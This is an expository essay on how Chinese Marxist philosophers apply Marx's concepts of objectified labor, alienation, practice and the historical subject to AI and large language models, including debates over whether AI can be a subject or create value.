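# Chinese Marxist philosophy on AI: objectified labor, alienation and whether machines can be subjects

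## Marx's terms and the Chinese institutions that use them

Marxism is the official philosophy of the People's Republic of China, and the country's universities employ many scholars to teach and develop it. Many of them now write about artificial intelligence, and much of their writing is about the old philosophical question of whether something people made can itself become a maker of history. Many Chinese Marxists think it cannot. They argue that AI is past human work stored in a machine, and that stored work cannot act in the relevant sense. Others in China, including some Marxists, think AI may come to have some or all of the features of a historical agent. Both sides use terms that Karl Marx (1818–1883) developed between the 1840s and the 1860s. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing these terms, because several of them ("practice", "subject", "alienation") have a narrower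 meaning in Marx than in ordinary speech.

### Objectification and alienation

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx uses the term objectification (对象化) for the process by which people put their abilities into a product that then exists apart from them. A carpenter, for example, puts skill into a table, which remains when the carpenter leaves. Marx sees nothing wrong with objectification. He thinks people learn what they are partly by looking at a world they have made.

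Objectification can become alienation (异化). Suppose the carpenter now works in a furniture factory. The firm sells the tables and uses the proceeds to buy machinery, which sets the pace of next month's work. What the workers made now has a power over them that they do not control. Marx describes four aspects of alienation. First, workers lose the product. Second, their work is no longer their own activity; as evidence, he notes that people shun such labor "like the plague" as soon as nothing compels them to do it. Third, they lose what he calls their species-being, the human capacity to make one's own life an object of will and thought, because free and conscious activity is reduced to a means of staying alive. Fourth, they become estranged from one another.

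For Marx, all production objectifies labor, but only some production alienates the worker. He says that labor's realization turns into a loss for the worker "under these economic conditions", by which he means private property and wage labor. G. W. F. Hegel, the philosopher from whom he took the terms, had treated objectification and alienation as the same thing, as Wu Xiaoming (2018) explains in *On the Critique of Speculative Dialectic in the 1844 Manuscripts* (论《1844 年经济学哲学手稿》对思辨辩证法的批判). For Hegel, a human being is essentially self-consciousness, and an object is self-consciousness in an outward form. Self-consciousness can return to itself only by overcoming the object. Wu compares this, crudely by his own admission, to a gas in liquid form, which has to stop being liquid before it can be a gas again. On Hegel's view, objects are a problem because they are outside the mind, so ending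 alienation would require doing away with objects as such. Marx answers that a being with no objects outside itself is no being at all. He would end alienation by changing the relations under which people make objects.

In the 1844 text, Marx also asks to whom the worker's product belongs if it confronts the worker as an alien power. He rules out nature and the gods, who on their own were never the lords of labor, and concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man." That power is another person, who owns the product. This argument by elimination works only if Marx considered every candidate. In 1844 he had no reason to consider an artefact that might itself be the master, which is the possibility at issue in the debate over AI.

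Marx wrote these manuscripts between April and August 1844, but they did not appear in print until 1932. By then, Marxist parties, including the Chinese one, had formed much of their doctrine without them. Some Marxists have treated the manuscripts' language as immature ever since.

### Practice and the human essence

In the spring of 1845 Marx wrote *Theses On Feuerbach*, eleven short notes on Ludwig Feuerbach, a German materialist he had admired. In them he complains that all earlier materialists treated the world only as something to look at, when people also act on it. He calls this action practice (实践), by which he means conscious, purposive and social activity that changes both the world and the person who acts.

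The last part of that definition is important. In the third thesis, Marx says that people change their circumstances and themselves together in practice. When a village digs an irrigation canal, it changes the valley, but some villagers also become surveyors and others enter a lasting dispute over water. A river that cuts the same channel changes the valley just as much, but it has no purpose and learns nothing. Marx later illustrated purpose better in *Capital*, where he compared a bee with an architect. A bee's cells would put many architects to shame, but even the worst architect imagines a building before constructing it.

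According to Wu, "practice" in the *Theses* is the new name for what Marx called objective activity in the 1844 manuscripts, meaning what a creature with a body does to real things. Marx contrasted it with the "pure activity" of a mind that acts only on itself.

In the sixth thesis, Marx writes that the human essence is in reality "the ensemble of the social relations", not an abstraction inherent in each single individual. Anatomy does not make anyone a serf or a wage worker. The same infant raised in a different set of relations would become a different adult, so examining one person in isolation would not reveal the human essence.

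Yang Xuegong (2014), in *The Problem of the Human Essence in the View of Broad Historical Materialism* (广义历史唯物主义视野中人的本质问题及其哲学意义), explains how practice and social relations can both be what makes us human by ranking them. In Yang's account, practice is the first-order essence, which separates people from animals, and social relations are a second-order essence that arises from practice. Yang reads Marx's sixth thesis on Feuerbach as advice on where to look for the human essence, rather than as a definition of it.

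Yang finds two meanings in Marx's talk of a human "species-essence". One is the production of the means of life, as it actually develops through history. The other is free and self-aware activity, the goal towards which history is supposed to move. A night shift in a garment factory fits the first meaning but hardly fits the second. So an author who claims that some being "cannot practise" should say which meaning they are using, since many people at work would fail the more demanding test.

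### Dead labor, living labor and the general intellect

Living labor (活劳动) is work that people are doing now. Objectified or dead labor (对象化劳动, 死劳动) is past work stored in a product, tool or machine. In a spinning mill, the spindle contains the past work of a miner and a smith, while the spinner who tends it is doing living labor. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx famously writes that capital is dead labor that "vampire-like, only lives by sucking living labour". He means that a factory's equipment produces nothing for its owner until the owner buys people's capacity to work, or labor-power, and puts it to use. Labor-power in use, Marx writes, "is labour itself", and in his economics only this living labor adds new value.

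For Marx, "dead" labor is still active. *The Fragment on Machines*, about twenty pages of the notebooks he filled in the winter and spring of 1857–58 (now known as the *Grundrisse*), describes a factory in which the worker no longer handles a tool but watches over a machine and guards against interruptions. The machine has the skill and the strength; it is "itself the virtuoso, with a soul of its own" in the mechanical laws that act through it. The science that makes it run is not in the worker's head, and reaches the worker only as an alien power. Marx writes that objectified labor confronts living labor as "the power which rules it".

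Marx's account of where the machine got its skill is less well known than his description of the machine as a virtuoso. He thinks the skill came mostly from the division of labor, with inventors playing a smaller part. The division of labor broke a craft into steps, which became more and more mechanical until a mechanism could take the worker's place. The worker's way of working passed into the machine, and the worker's own ability lost value as a result.

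The same pages contain the phrase "general intellect" (一般智力), Marx's name for social knowledge once it has become a force of production. Nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs, he writes; these are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". A telegraph clerk who knows no physics still relies on the work of several generations of physicists. Marx thought that the growth of such equipment showed how far a society's knowledge had become directly productive. He wrote the phrase in English in a German manuscript, and *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, reads it as an echo of the March of Intellect, a British enthusiasm for mass education in the 1820s. The phrase has become influential, but Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, points out that the concept occurs nowhere else in Marx and that the fragment's main theme is fixed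 capital, the durable equipment that a firm uses up slowly.

Marx thought that workers in a mechanized factory live under the rule of their own past labor, but he also says that machinery is not capital by nature. A machine would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. Machinery makes workers dependent only insofar as it serves as fixed capital, and it does so only because the people around it work for wages. At the end of the fragment, Marx considers society as a whole. He treats every fixed thing as a passing moment in the process, and writes that "its only subjects are the individuals", in the relations they keep making and remaking with one another.

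The most natural reading of these passages together is that the machine's power is real but comes from a social relation, and would disappear if that relation ended. Still, readers who want to show that Marx saw machinery as a living organism that swallows its attendants can find sentences to quote less than twenty pages before the denial.

### What Chinese Marxists mean by a subject

The subject (主体) is the one who acts and knows, as opposed to the thing acted on or known. A historical subject (历史主体) is a being or group whose own activity makes history. For Marx's followers, the standard example is the working class.

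He Lai and Xu Guozheng (2020), in *From the "Thinking Subject" to the "Species Subject"* (从“我思主体”到“类主体”), explain the Marxist notion of the subject through the ideas it replaced. René Descartes doubted everything he could and found that he could not doubt that he was doubting. Descartes made the thinking self the foundation, and everything else got its standing from its relation to that self. He and Xu see two problems with this "thinking subject". It is confined to its own consciousness, so it cannot show how it reaches an object outside. It also cannot prove that other people exist as subjects and has no particular reason to recognize them, which is why He and Xu associate it with a will to control. Immanuel Kant held that the mind constructs the objects it knows, but this left an unknowable "thing in itself" behind them. Hegel brought mind and world together, but He and Xu judge that he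 did so only inside the mind.

In He and Xu's reading, Marx begins from practice instead. Someone who works on things alongside other people is already in contact with the world and with others, so there is no barrier to overcome. He and Xu call such a person the "species subject" (类主体). They credit the concept to Marx, although in the sentences they quote, he writes of people treating themselves as a species. They rely on a 1996 essay by the philosopher Gao Qinghai for the idea that a person exists only in unity with others and with the world.

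A person can lose this kind of subjecthood, so being born human is not enough to be a subject in the full sense. He and Xu write that workers in capitalist society have no true subjecthood, even if they are legally free and equal, because abstract forces, above all the logic of capital, govern them through alienated labor. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx puts the same thought more hopefully, writing that free time turns the person who has it into "a different subject", who then returns to production changed.

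Whether it is necessary is a separate question, which He and Xu do not argue. They were writing about Marx's break with Descartes, not about machines, and they assume that the species in "species subject" is human, which is reasonable for their purpose. But anyone who uses the term to show that a machine cannot be a subject is assuming the conclusion, unless they can also name some feature of practice that the machine lacks.

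### Where the work happens, and what makes it official

In Chinese universities, schools of Marxism (马克思主义学院) and philosophy departments both do this work. Schools of Marxism teach the courses in Marxism and political thought that all undergraduates must take, and they train graduate students in "Marxist theory", a separate discipline in China. Philosophy departments treat Marxist philosophy as one branch of the subject, alongside Chinese and Western philosophy, logic, ethics and the philosophy of science. Outside the universities, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body founded in 1977 that answers to the central government, has both an institute of philosophy and an academy of Marxism.

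Of the philosophers quoted so far, He and Xu are from Jilin University, Wu is from Fudan and Yang is from Peking University. All four also have ties to the state. He and Xu acknowledge a major grant from the National Social Science Fund and another from the Ministry of Education, and Wu also acknowledges the Social Science Fund. Yang has held office in the national society for dialectical materialism and won a CASS prize for his doctoral thesis. A grant acknowledgment identifies the funder but is little evidence of what the funder wanted the paper to say. He and Xu's paper contrasts Marx's species subject with the thinking self of Descartes, Kant and Hegel, and nothing in that argument indicates that it was publicly funded.

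The official framework is the version of Marxism that the Chinese Communist Party, rather than the academic profession, defines and sets as the guide for philosophy and social science. The state constitution names Marxism-Leninism among the country's guiding doctrines. In May 2016 Xi Jinping told a meeting of scholars that the guidance of Marxism fundamentally distinguishes Chinese philosophy and social science from other kinds. The Party's propaganda department oversees the National Social Science Fund, and the Party sponsors a series of standard textbooks.

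The official reading of Marx has changed a good deal over the years, and scholars can say so in print. In his paper, for example, Yang argues that the traditional textbooks started from a nature that exists apart from people and always gave the object priority over the subject, so that human beings largely disappeared from their account of Marx. The human question was once a forbidden zone, and people went pale at the mention of it. Yang blames the textbooks for this, not Marx. Scholars usually disagree with an official reading in this way, by going back to the texts and claiming to interpret them more accurately.

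### The dispute over socialist alienation, 1983–84

The limits of that method became clear in 1983. Marx had tied alienation to private property, and China had put nearly all of its industry under public ownership in the 1950s. This raised the question of whether alienation could still exist in China.

Wang Ruoshui thought that socialist society could produce alienation. He had studied philosophy at Peking University and was an editor of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, when he published the essay "A Defense of Humanism" in 1983, according to *The Subjectivity in Dilemma* (Lei, 2024), a master's thesis on the Marxist humanists of the 1980s. In March 1983, Zhou Yang said in a speech at the Central Party School on the centenary of Marx's death that socialist society produced alienation too. Zhou had overseen literature for the Party before the Cultural Revolution (1966–76) and had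 spent much of that decade in prison. He found alienation in economic blunders that turned people's work against them, in officials who used the power the people had lent them to dominate the people, and in the cult of the leader.

Hu Qiaomu, one of the Party's senior theorists, replied in a long lecture at the same school in January 1984. He accepted humanism as a set of ethical principles but rejected it as a theory of history, and he denied that socialism generates alienation. Hu considered the abuses that Zhou described to be remnants of the old society or faults in particular institutions and policies, which the Party could correct.

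The main philosophical question is whether alienation is a general pattern, in which people make something that comes to rule them, or a specific result of private property and wage labor. Hu could cite Marx's words "under these economic conditions" to support the second view. Zhou's side could cite the same passage for the first, because Marx compares the worker's loss to religion, where the more people put into God, the less they keep in themselves. That kind of alienation is far older than capitalism, and it describes a leader cult fairly well.

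The matter had been settled politically before Hu spoke. Late in 1983, during a campaign against "spiritual pollution", Zhou publicly criticized himself and Wang lost his post at the newspaper. The leadership was divided, however. According to Lei, Hu Qiaomu and his ally Deng Liqun organized a conference to rebuke Wang's tendency, while the reformers Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang thought that Wang's essay agreed with the direction of reform, and the struggle over Marxist humanism lasted another decade. The struggle was partly over who counted as a Marxist. An obituary in *The New York Times* described Wang as a leading liberal intellectual who remained a devoted Marxist until his death. Lei thinks that nobody can be both, and counts him as a liberal. The critic Cui Weiping, whom Lei quotes, compares Wang and his colleagues to religious reformers who kept the Bible and fought the Church.

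Chinese scholars kept using this vocabulary after the purge. Yang describes how the quarrel over humanism and alienation led to a debate on subjectivity in the middle and late 1980s, and then to a boom in "human studies" in the 1990s. Scholars came to agree only that human beings are among the things Marx's philosophy studies, so the old charge that it has no place for them is wrong. Yang complains that this research still had not treated the human as a dimension internal to the philosophy. By 2020 He and Xu could write in a mainstream journal that alienated labor kills the worker's subjecthood, though they were writing about workers in capitalist society.

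## The case that AI is objectified human labor and cannot be a subject

To show that a machine cannot be a subject, a Marxist has to name something in practice that the machine lacks. Yuan Wei (2021), an assistant professor at the School of Marxism of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, names several such things in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？). He was answering people who feared that AI would end human history, among them the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Yuan thinks this fear rests on a hidden assumption, that AI is a kind of person and a more capable one than anybody now alive. He sets out to show that the assumption is false:

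1. Practice is what makes people human.
2. Practice is purposive, creative and self-aware, and the activity of AI is none of these.
3. People who practise put their own powers into objects, and getting to know those objects changes them. Neither happens with AI.
4. AI therefore cannot practise and is not human. It is a product of human practice, "machine 2.0".
5. AI therefore cannot surpass people in every respect, and cannot rule them.

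Yuan bases the claim that practice makes people human on Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who wrote that labor created man himself. Engels meant that work shaped the human body and brain over the long evolution from ape to human. Yuan therefore sees practice as the source of everything else people can do. If he is right, a machine that plays Go or writes letters without engaging in practice must have got the ability from someone who does.

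### Purpose, creativity and self-awareness

Yuan bases his account of purpose on Marx's architect, who, unlike the bee, imagines the building before constructing it. He denies that AI does this, and considers the two main ways of building it. In symbolic AI, programmers write rules, and a chatbot of this type applies them to a question to retrieve a stored reply. A neural network uses a learning algorithm to adjust itself to examples. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned the game this way. Yuan argues that the network is still carrying out instructions, only less directly, because the algorithm fixed from the start how it would learn and within what limits.

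That does not quite follow, because evolution also fixed in advance how infants learn and within what limits, and infants grow up to have purposes. Marx's comparison, taken literally, depends only on whether the builder has the result in mind beforehand, and some AI systems now do something close to that. Wen Xu (2025), a researcher at Fudan University, discusses OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024, in *Objectified Digital-Intelligent Labor* (对象化数智劳动). In Wen's description, o1 breaks a hard problem into simple steps, corrects its own mistakes and picks the best solution. This looks more like the architect than the bee. A defender of Yuan would do better to admit that there is a plan and ask whose purpose it serves. A person wanted the problem solved, and nothing in Wen's description suggests that o1 wanted anything.

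Yuan's claim about creativity has held up less well. He points out that trains, electric lamps and computers do not occur in nature and that people had to imagine them first. He argues that AI can only do what its algorithm allows, so it will never find a method outside that range, let alone invent something. Yuan submitted the paper in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and his examples are speech recognition, game-playing and simple chatbots, which had a narrow range. A model that can produce any sentence in several languages has a range so wide that staying inside it is hardly a limitation. Yuan could still say that a system's algorithm must permit everything it produces. That is true, but it does not set AI apart from human inventors, whose brain chemistry must also permit every idea they have.

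On self-awareness, Yuan cites what Marx wrote in 1844 about conscious life activity. He writes that AlphaGo won at Go without knowing that it was playing Go. To support this, he retells the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Yuan says that an AI system is in the same position as Searle in the room, and that activity of this kind is merely mechanical motion.

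The thought experiment shows that good answers do not prove understanding, but it leaves open whether something that follows rules could understand. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the question should be whether the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese.

A Marxist, though, would be most interested in the set of rules, which somebody who knew Chinese must have written. The skill that the readers outside notice is real, but it belongs to whoever wrote the rules, whose past work Searle uses when he follows them. Although Yuan does not make this point, it connects his argument to the theory of objectified labor, and accepting it does not require settling what understanding is. The point is harder to apply to a neural network, which has no single author and whose equivalent of the rules comes from the writing of millions of people.

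### Needs, and what learning changes

Yuan says that when people work on an object, they shape it by an "inner measure", meaning the needs they are aware of having. AI has no needs, whether for food, drink, shelter and clothes or for beauty. He thinks it lacks even the instincts an animal has. So it has no powers of its own to put into an object, and what it makes does not express anything in it.

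This is the strongest part of Yuan's case. It explains why a plan that a machine produces would still be somebody else's plan, and it does not depend on any limit to the machine's abilities. A much better Go program would still not care about winning. An opponent would have to argue either that an AI system can have needs or that a being can have purposes without needs, and it is not easy to establish either by testing what a system can do.

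Practice also changes the person who acts, and Yuan denies that anything similar happens to AI. He writes that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, gives a system one way of handling one kind of situation, and that the system can do nothing outside that situation until someone adds new algorithms. He quotes the writer Piero Scaruffi's claim that neural networks have not learned anything. Yuan's description was fair to AlphaGo, which could play only Go, but it does not fit a language model that translates, summarizes and writes computer code with the same internal numbers. A better reply for Yuan would be that training alters the model without enriching anybody's life, since he thinks of learning as a subject's own development, but this reply relies again on the point about needs.

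Yuan concludes that AI is the objectification of essential human powers (人的本质力量), the capacities that people develop and display in what they make. Earlier machines replaced physical work, and machine 2.0 can also replace some mental work. He calls it obvious that such a machine cannot surpass or rule humanity, and gives no separate argument for this. Whether something must be a subject to endanger people is a further question. Yuan attributes AI's dangers to the way people use it, which he thinks ultimately depends on the mode of production.

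### AI as a more advanced machine

In *The View of Machines in "Capital" and What It Suggests about the Application of AI* (《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示), the philosopher of technology Xiao Feng (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how machines work, without relying on a theory of human nature. Xiao thinks that computers break down information processing as the factories Marx described broke down crafts. A program divides a complicated task into simpler ones, ultimately operations on zeros and ones, performs these at great speed without tiring, and combines the results. He calls an algorithm a kind of assembly line. He also coins the term "artificial physical strength" (人工体能) for what steam engines provided, which makes artificial intelligence look like the next item in a series.

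Xiao argues from this that machines cannot replace people, even though each machine must be better than people at its own task to be worth building. A machine gets its speed and precision from repeating one simplified operation, so it lacks a person's ability to coordinate many things and adapt to surprises. He concludes that fearing AI will overtake human beings as a whole is the same mistake as fearing that a single loom will master every craft.

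This was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, when one system recognized faces, another translated and another played Go. The breakdown into zeros and ones supports the argument less than Xiao suggests, because every digital program breaks down that way, however many tasks it performs. He also qualified his claim by allowing that engineers might combine many specialized systems into one with increasingly comprehensive abilities, as factories had combined single machines into a system that could nearly match a skilled hand.

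Xiao also explains the fear by comparing it to that of workers beside the first steam-driven machines, who felt inferior to the machines and had to move at their pace. People now feel something similar when a computer wins a quiz show, or when they have to enter their details exactly as a ticket system requires. Xiao says that people remain the only subjects even when they appear to obey the machine, because only people can understand machines, and machines cannot understand people. That claim is harder to defend for current AI than for a ticket system.

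Chen Zhong (2024), a professor at Soochow University, classifies AI as a more advanced form of what Marx called the working machine (工具机). In *Marx's Thought on the "Machine System" and Its Methodological Implications* (马克思的“机器体系”思想及其方法论意蕴), he starts from Marx's division of developed machinery into an engine, a transmission and a working machine, which takes the tool out of the worker's hand and uses it. Marx dated the industrial revolution from the working machine, not from the steam engine. Like older working machines, AI produces things to people's designs, but it makes knowledge and other intellectual products instead of physical goods. The classification is apt, since Marx thought the working machine took over the worker's skill, while the engine took over only muscle.

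Chen then says that the total replacement of humans by AI is a theme for literature and science fiction, not a scientific proposition. He offers no evidence about AI systems to support this. His analogy gives a reason to expect AI to take over skills, as earlier machinery did, but no reason to expect AI to stop before it has taken over all of them. He admits that the system may seem to have become an independent being, with people as mere links in it, but he counters this with Marx's hope that machinery will free people's time for better things. He guesses that Marx would probably have used ChatGPT to search the literature, and that work on *Capital* would have gone more smoothly.

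Other Chinese readers of the same passages in Marx are less sure that machines cannot be subjects. Chen quotes Gao Qiqi, who sees a "quasi-subjectivity" in Marx's machine system, and An Qinian, who says that in automatic production the machine acts as the subject in place of the worker.

### The labor inside a language model

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within two years scholars were applying the theory of objectified labor to it in detail. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text. Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine the model's output. Engineers feed the model enormous amounts of writing while an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting what comes next.

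Xiao Feng's *An Inquiry into Large AI Models Based on Marx's Theory of Objectified Labor* (基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究, 2024) describes a large AI model as both a product and a tool of labor. As a product, it contains the past work of the people who designed, programmed, trained and corrected it, collected and labelled its data, and made its hardware, as well as the human knowledge in its training text. As a tool, it brings this past work into new work, as a spindle does in a mill. Xiao cites Marx's remark that reproducing a scientific result takes far less labor than finding it did. Someone who asks a model a question draws on many people's years of study in a few seconds. For this reason Xiao calls large models the present-day form of what Marx called the general intellect.

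Suppose a hotel manager in Guangzhou receives a complaint in French that a guest's room had no hot water. The manager speaks little French and asks a language model to draft an apology.

The model can write French because it was trained on French that people wrote. The writers included novelists, journalists, people who answered grammar questions on internet forums, and hotel staff who apologized for faulty boilers. Hardly any of them knew that they were contributing to a machine. Training turned patterns in their sentences into parameters, which the model uses to produce new sentences of the same kind rather than copy stored text.

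The apology's courtesy comes partly from annotators, often paid by the piece, who write sample answers or compare two drafts and mark the better one. If the apology does not blame the guest for using the shower at a busy time, somebody has probably marked down drafts that blamed people in this way. Engineers designed the network, chose and cleaned the text, ran the training and fixed what went wrong. All this work depended on the people who etched, tested and packaged the processors, who in turn depended on miners and power station crews. Xiao counts this material labor too, though he is much more interested in the knowledge labor.

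Wen adds the people who used the model before, whose requests and corrections also supplied text that a firm could use to train the next version. Whether a particular conversation is used this way depends on the firm and the user's settings. Wen distinguishes "training data" from the "generated data" a model produces, which can itself be used for training. According to Wen, the amount of text that goes into large models has grown about a hundredfold since 2020, from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to around ten trillion. Wen's main point is that the manager sees only a finished letter, not the labor that went into it, and so credits the model with abilities that came from other people.

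The manager contributes living labor. She knows that the boiler failed on Tuesday, decides to refund one night and types this into the request. She then deletes from the draft a promise of free breakfast that the model made up, and sends the letter under her own name. Xiao mentions this kind of correction, because models invent things and users have to check the output. The technicians who keep the data center's servers running also contribute living labor. Without it, Wen writes, a model is "a pile of useless code".

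The hard part of the example is the few seconds between the request and the draft, when the model composes a French letter that nobody has written before. The theory of objectified labor treats this like the turning of a spindle, which past labor made possible and living labor set off. The theory convincingly explains where the model's French comes from, but the origin of an ability does not rule out that whoever has it is a subject. A French-speaking receptionist would also have learned the language from other people, and from many of the same books. She differs from the model because she wants to be paid, to be thought well of and to go home. The history of the model's abilities is therefore not enough to explain why she is working and the model is not, and the explanation also needs something like Yuan's point about needs.

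The example also supports Wen's argument less well if the hotel automates further. It might set up an AI agent, a model that can take actions in other computer systems, to read complaints, look up bookings and pay refunds below a certain sum. The manager's living labor then shrinks to writing the policy and glancing at a monthly report. Wen could still say that the agent would be useless without people to set it up and maintain it. But most people would also be useless if nobody had raised them, and that dependence does not stop them from being subjects.

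### Xiao Feng's movable line

Xiao sees this difficulty and concedes that a trained model is not entirely dead labor. Marx calls objectified labor dead because it is static. Xiao agrees that a model is static, since its structure and parameters are fixed and people can store it or copy it to another computer. But he also finds life in it, because it answers flexibly, proposes further questions, and improves with use. When a person and a model write a text together, it becomes hard to say who contributed what. He compares sources of advice and places the model somewhere between a teacher in the room, who does living labor, and a book, which offers only objectified labor.

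Xiao concludes that the line between objectified and living labor has become blurred and movable. He describes the whole history of technology as objectified labor advancing into the territory of living labor. If models continue to learn by themselves, he writes, they may become agents that people can regard as a "new type of subject", capable of living labor. For now, he suggests more cautiously that a person and a model may form a "hybrid subject".

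In his 2019 paper, Xiao held that a general-purpose AI would be hard to build on a single device because each machine does one job. Five years later, he sees large models moving towards general-purpose AI and cites researchers who regard some of them as early versions of it. He does not comment on the change. He deserves credit for letting the new systems alter his view, but his earlier argument against AI overtaking humans as a whole depended on machines being narrow, and he no longer says that they are.

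Xiao may have conceded more than he needed to. One of his reasons is that human and machine contributions are hard to separate in the finished text. This reason is weak because two things can be thoroughly mixed in a product and still differ in kind. Xiao's own example is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift heavy things. He says that nobody can tell how much of the lifting the wearer did and how much the frame did. That may be so, but nobody concludes that the frame is doing living labor.

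Xiao's other reason, that the model learns, seems stronger at first. Spindles do not learn, and a thing that improved by its own activity would be unlike any tool Marx described. But Xiao takes back much of this in his closing pages, where he says that people still have to provide the environment, data and guidance, and that the model's "self-evolution" happens only in interaction with people. In an ordinary chat service, the parameters stay the same while someone is typing, and engineers later use records of conversations to train a new version. Much of the vitality that Xiao attributes to the model is therefore the living labor of users and engineers, as his theory would have implied before he amended it. His amendment would be much better founded for a system that gathered its own experience and ran its own training.

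Wen quotes Xiao's paper with approval, but he follows Marx in insisting that the real subject of model production is the people whose labor goes into it. In one sentence, however, he predicts that the large model will gradually break away from earlier social relations and become the 主体 that creates new ones. He does not explain how this fits with the rest of his argument. The apparent inconsistency may come from the word 主体, which means "subject" in philosophy but in ordinary use can also mean the main part of something. Wen may only have meant that models will be the main force in the digital economy.

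### The social brain

Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Institute of Literature at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the confusion about AI comes from overlooking a much older invention. *The Automatic Social Mechanical Brain* (自动社会机械大脑) compares three instruments people have used to produce intelligence.

| Instrument | Biological? | Individual or social? | Produces intelligence by itself? |
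|---|---|---|---|
| A person's brain | Yes | Individual | Yes |
| Writing and other symbols | No | Social | No |
| AI computers | No | Social | Yes |

Human intelligence has existed outside individual minds since people began to write thousands of years ago. No single person has ever known all of mathematics, yet it is still human knowledge. Steam-driven industry then used this shared knowledge to replace the craft secrets of individual workers. On Liu's account, AI continues this process. Developers built systems such as ChatGPT from the world's stock of writing, and these systems are new in that they generate results automatically, which writing cannot do.

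Liu thinks this automatic quality misleads people. Nobody mistakes a library for an alien mind, because books don't respond to questions. When a machine uses the same stock of knowledge to respond, people start to call its intelligence non-human. Liu says this is a mistake in logic. AI's intelligence is social rather than individual, but society consists of human beings, so social intelligence is human intelligence.

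Yuan uses the Chinese room to argue that AI understands nothing and merely moves. Liu disagrees. He says that a computer which turns disordered information into ordered products by itself clearly has intelligence, and he criticizes those who deny it. He equally opposes the view that human thought is nothing more than computation. Liu's version is more durable because it allows AI to be very intelligent while holding that its intelligence belongs to society, so it does not become less plausible each time a new model does something a skeptic had ruled out.

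The weakness in Liu's argument is its use of the word "human". A language model is human in the sense that people made it out of human knowledge. Liu needs a stronger sense, in which the intelligence remains a power of society and not a separate party. The first sense does not guarantee the second. Parents make a child and teach it everything it knows at first, yet the child is a separate person. Liu would presumably answer that a child has a life of its own and an AI system does not. That may be right, but his classification of instruments does not establish it.

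Liu is mainly concerned that people who treat AI as a new species mistake a sociological problem, who owns and controls AI, for an ontological one, what AI is. He compares this to the mistake of the Luddites, English workers who smashed steam-powered looms in the early nineteenth century. Marx wrote that workers needed time to learn to attack the way society used machines and not the machines themselves. Liu thinks that talk of a superhuman AI, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction of a new species of "god-men", repeats the mistake. He also compares such talk to religion as Engels explained it, in which people see the natural and social forces that dominate them as supernatural beings. Liu notes that a farmer never feels ruled by a hoe, but a worker on an assembly line does feel ruled by the machinery and mistakes it for the real ruler.

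### Responsibility and moral subjects

Xiao wrote in 2019 that even when a machine causes a terrible accident, people know that the machine is not at fault and that somebody managed or used it badly. Yuan's premises about practice give a reason to say the same of AI agents, even though they seem to choose what they do. A moral subject has to act for ends of its own, know what it is doing, and be able to answer to other people and change because of what they say. If AI cannot practise, an AI agent does none of these things. It also has nothing to lose, so it is hard to see what blaming or punishing it would mean.

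Suppose that the hotel's agent wrongly refuses refunds to forty guests. The hotel and the software company could both blame the AI, which cannot refund anyone. But a manager chose to let the agent handle complaints alone, and a developer chose to sell it before testing it on complaints in French. Treating the agent as a moral subject would draw attention away from these decisions. This is a small-scale example of Liu's point about the Luddites. The point has some force even for someone who rejects the argument from practice, because it concerns the effects of letting people blame a machine.

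An AI system could still be legally liable without being a subject. Courts hold companies liable even though companies have no consciousness or bodily needs. A legislature could similarly make an AI agent liable, backed by a compulsory insurance fund, but it would be dangerous to let the agent's liability replace its owner's.

Denying that AI is a moral subject also doesn't settle which people are responsible. Yuan mentions this among the worries of pessimists, who say that AI's partial autonomy makes it hard to decide who should answer for the results. Tracing the labor stored in the agent adds the novelists, the forum users, the annotators and the chip workers to a list of candidates that already includes the manager and the developer. Most of these people had no say in what the agent would do. The refusals are the fault of the people who could have prevented them, who may have contributed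 very little of the labor.

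## Why machines are said to create no value

Marx's economics gives Chinese Marxists another reason to treat AI as stored labor, whether or not a machine has needs or a mind. In his theory, only living labor adds new value, while a machine just passes on the value that earlier work put into it. If AI did every job, on his account there would be no new value and no profit. His critics reply that if an economy without workers were profitable, it would prove him wrong.

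### Value and profit in labor hours

Marx distinguishes the value of a product from its usefulness. A shirt is useful because it keeps someone warm. Its value is the labor a society normally needs to produce it, so a slow tailor does not make a more valuable shirt. If a sewing machine took 1,000 hours to build and wears out after 10,000 shirts, it adds a tenth of an hour of labor to the value of each. The machine may save far more labor than it took to build, but once every tailor has one, the saving makes shirts cheaper and creates no extra value.

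Labor-power is the exception. Its value is the labor needed to produce what a worker lives on, say four hours a day. A worker who works eight hours creates eight hours of new value. The employer pays for four and keeps the other four, which Marx calls surplus value and considers the source of all profit.

Constant capital (c) is what firms spend on machines, buildings and materials. Variable capital (v) is what they spend on wages. With surplus value written as s, the profit rate is s/(c+v). In this invented economy all the figures are labor hours:

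| | Before AI | After AI | With no workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant capital (c) | 600 | 900 | Any amount |
| Variable capital (v) | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Surplus value (s) | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| New value (v+s) | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Profit rate, s/(c+v) | 25% | About 5.3% | 0% |

AI now does 300 of the 400 hours of work that people used to do. The remaining workers still get half of the new value they create, but there is much less of it. Employers cannot restore the old profit rate by cutting wages, because even if people worked for nothing, surplus value would be at most 100 hours on a capital of 900, or about 11%.

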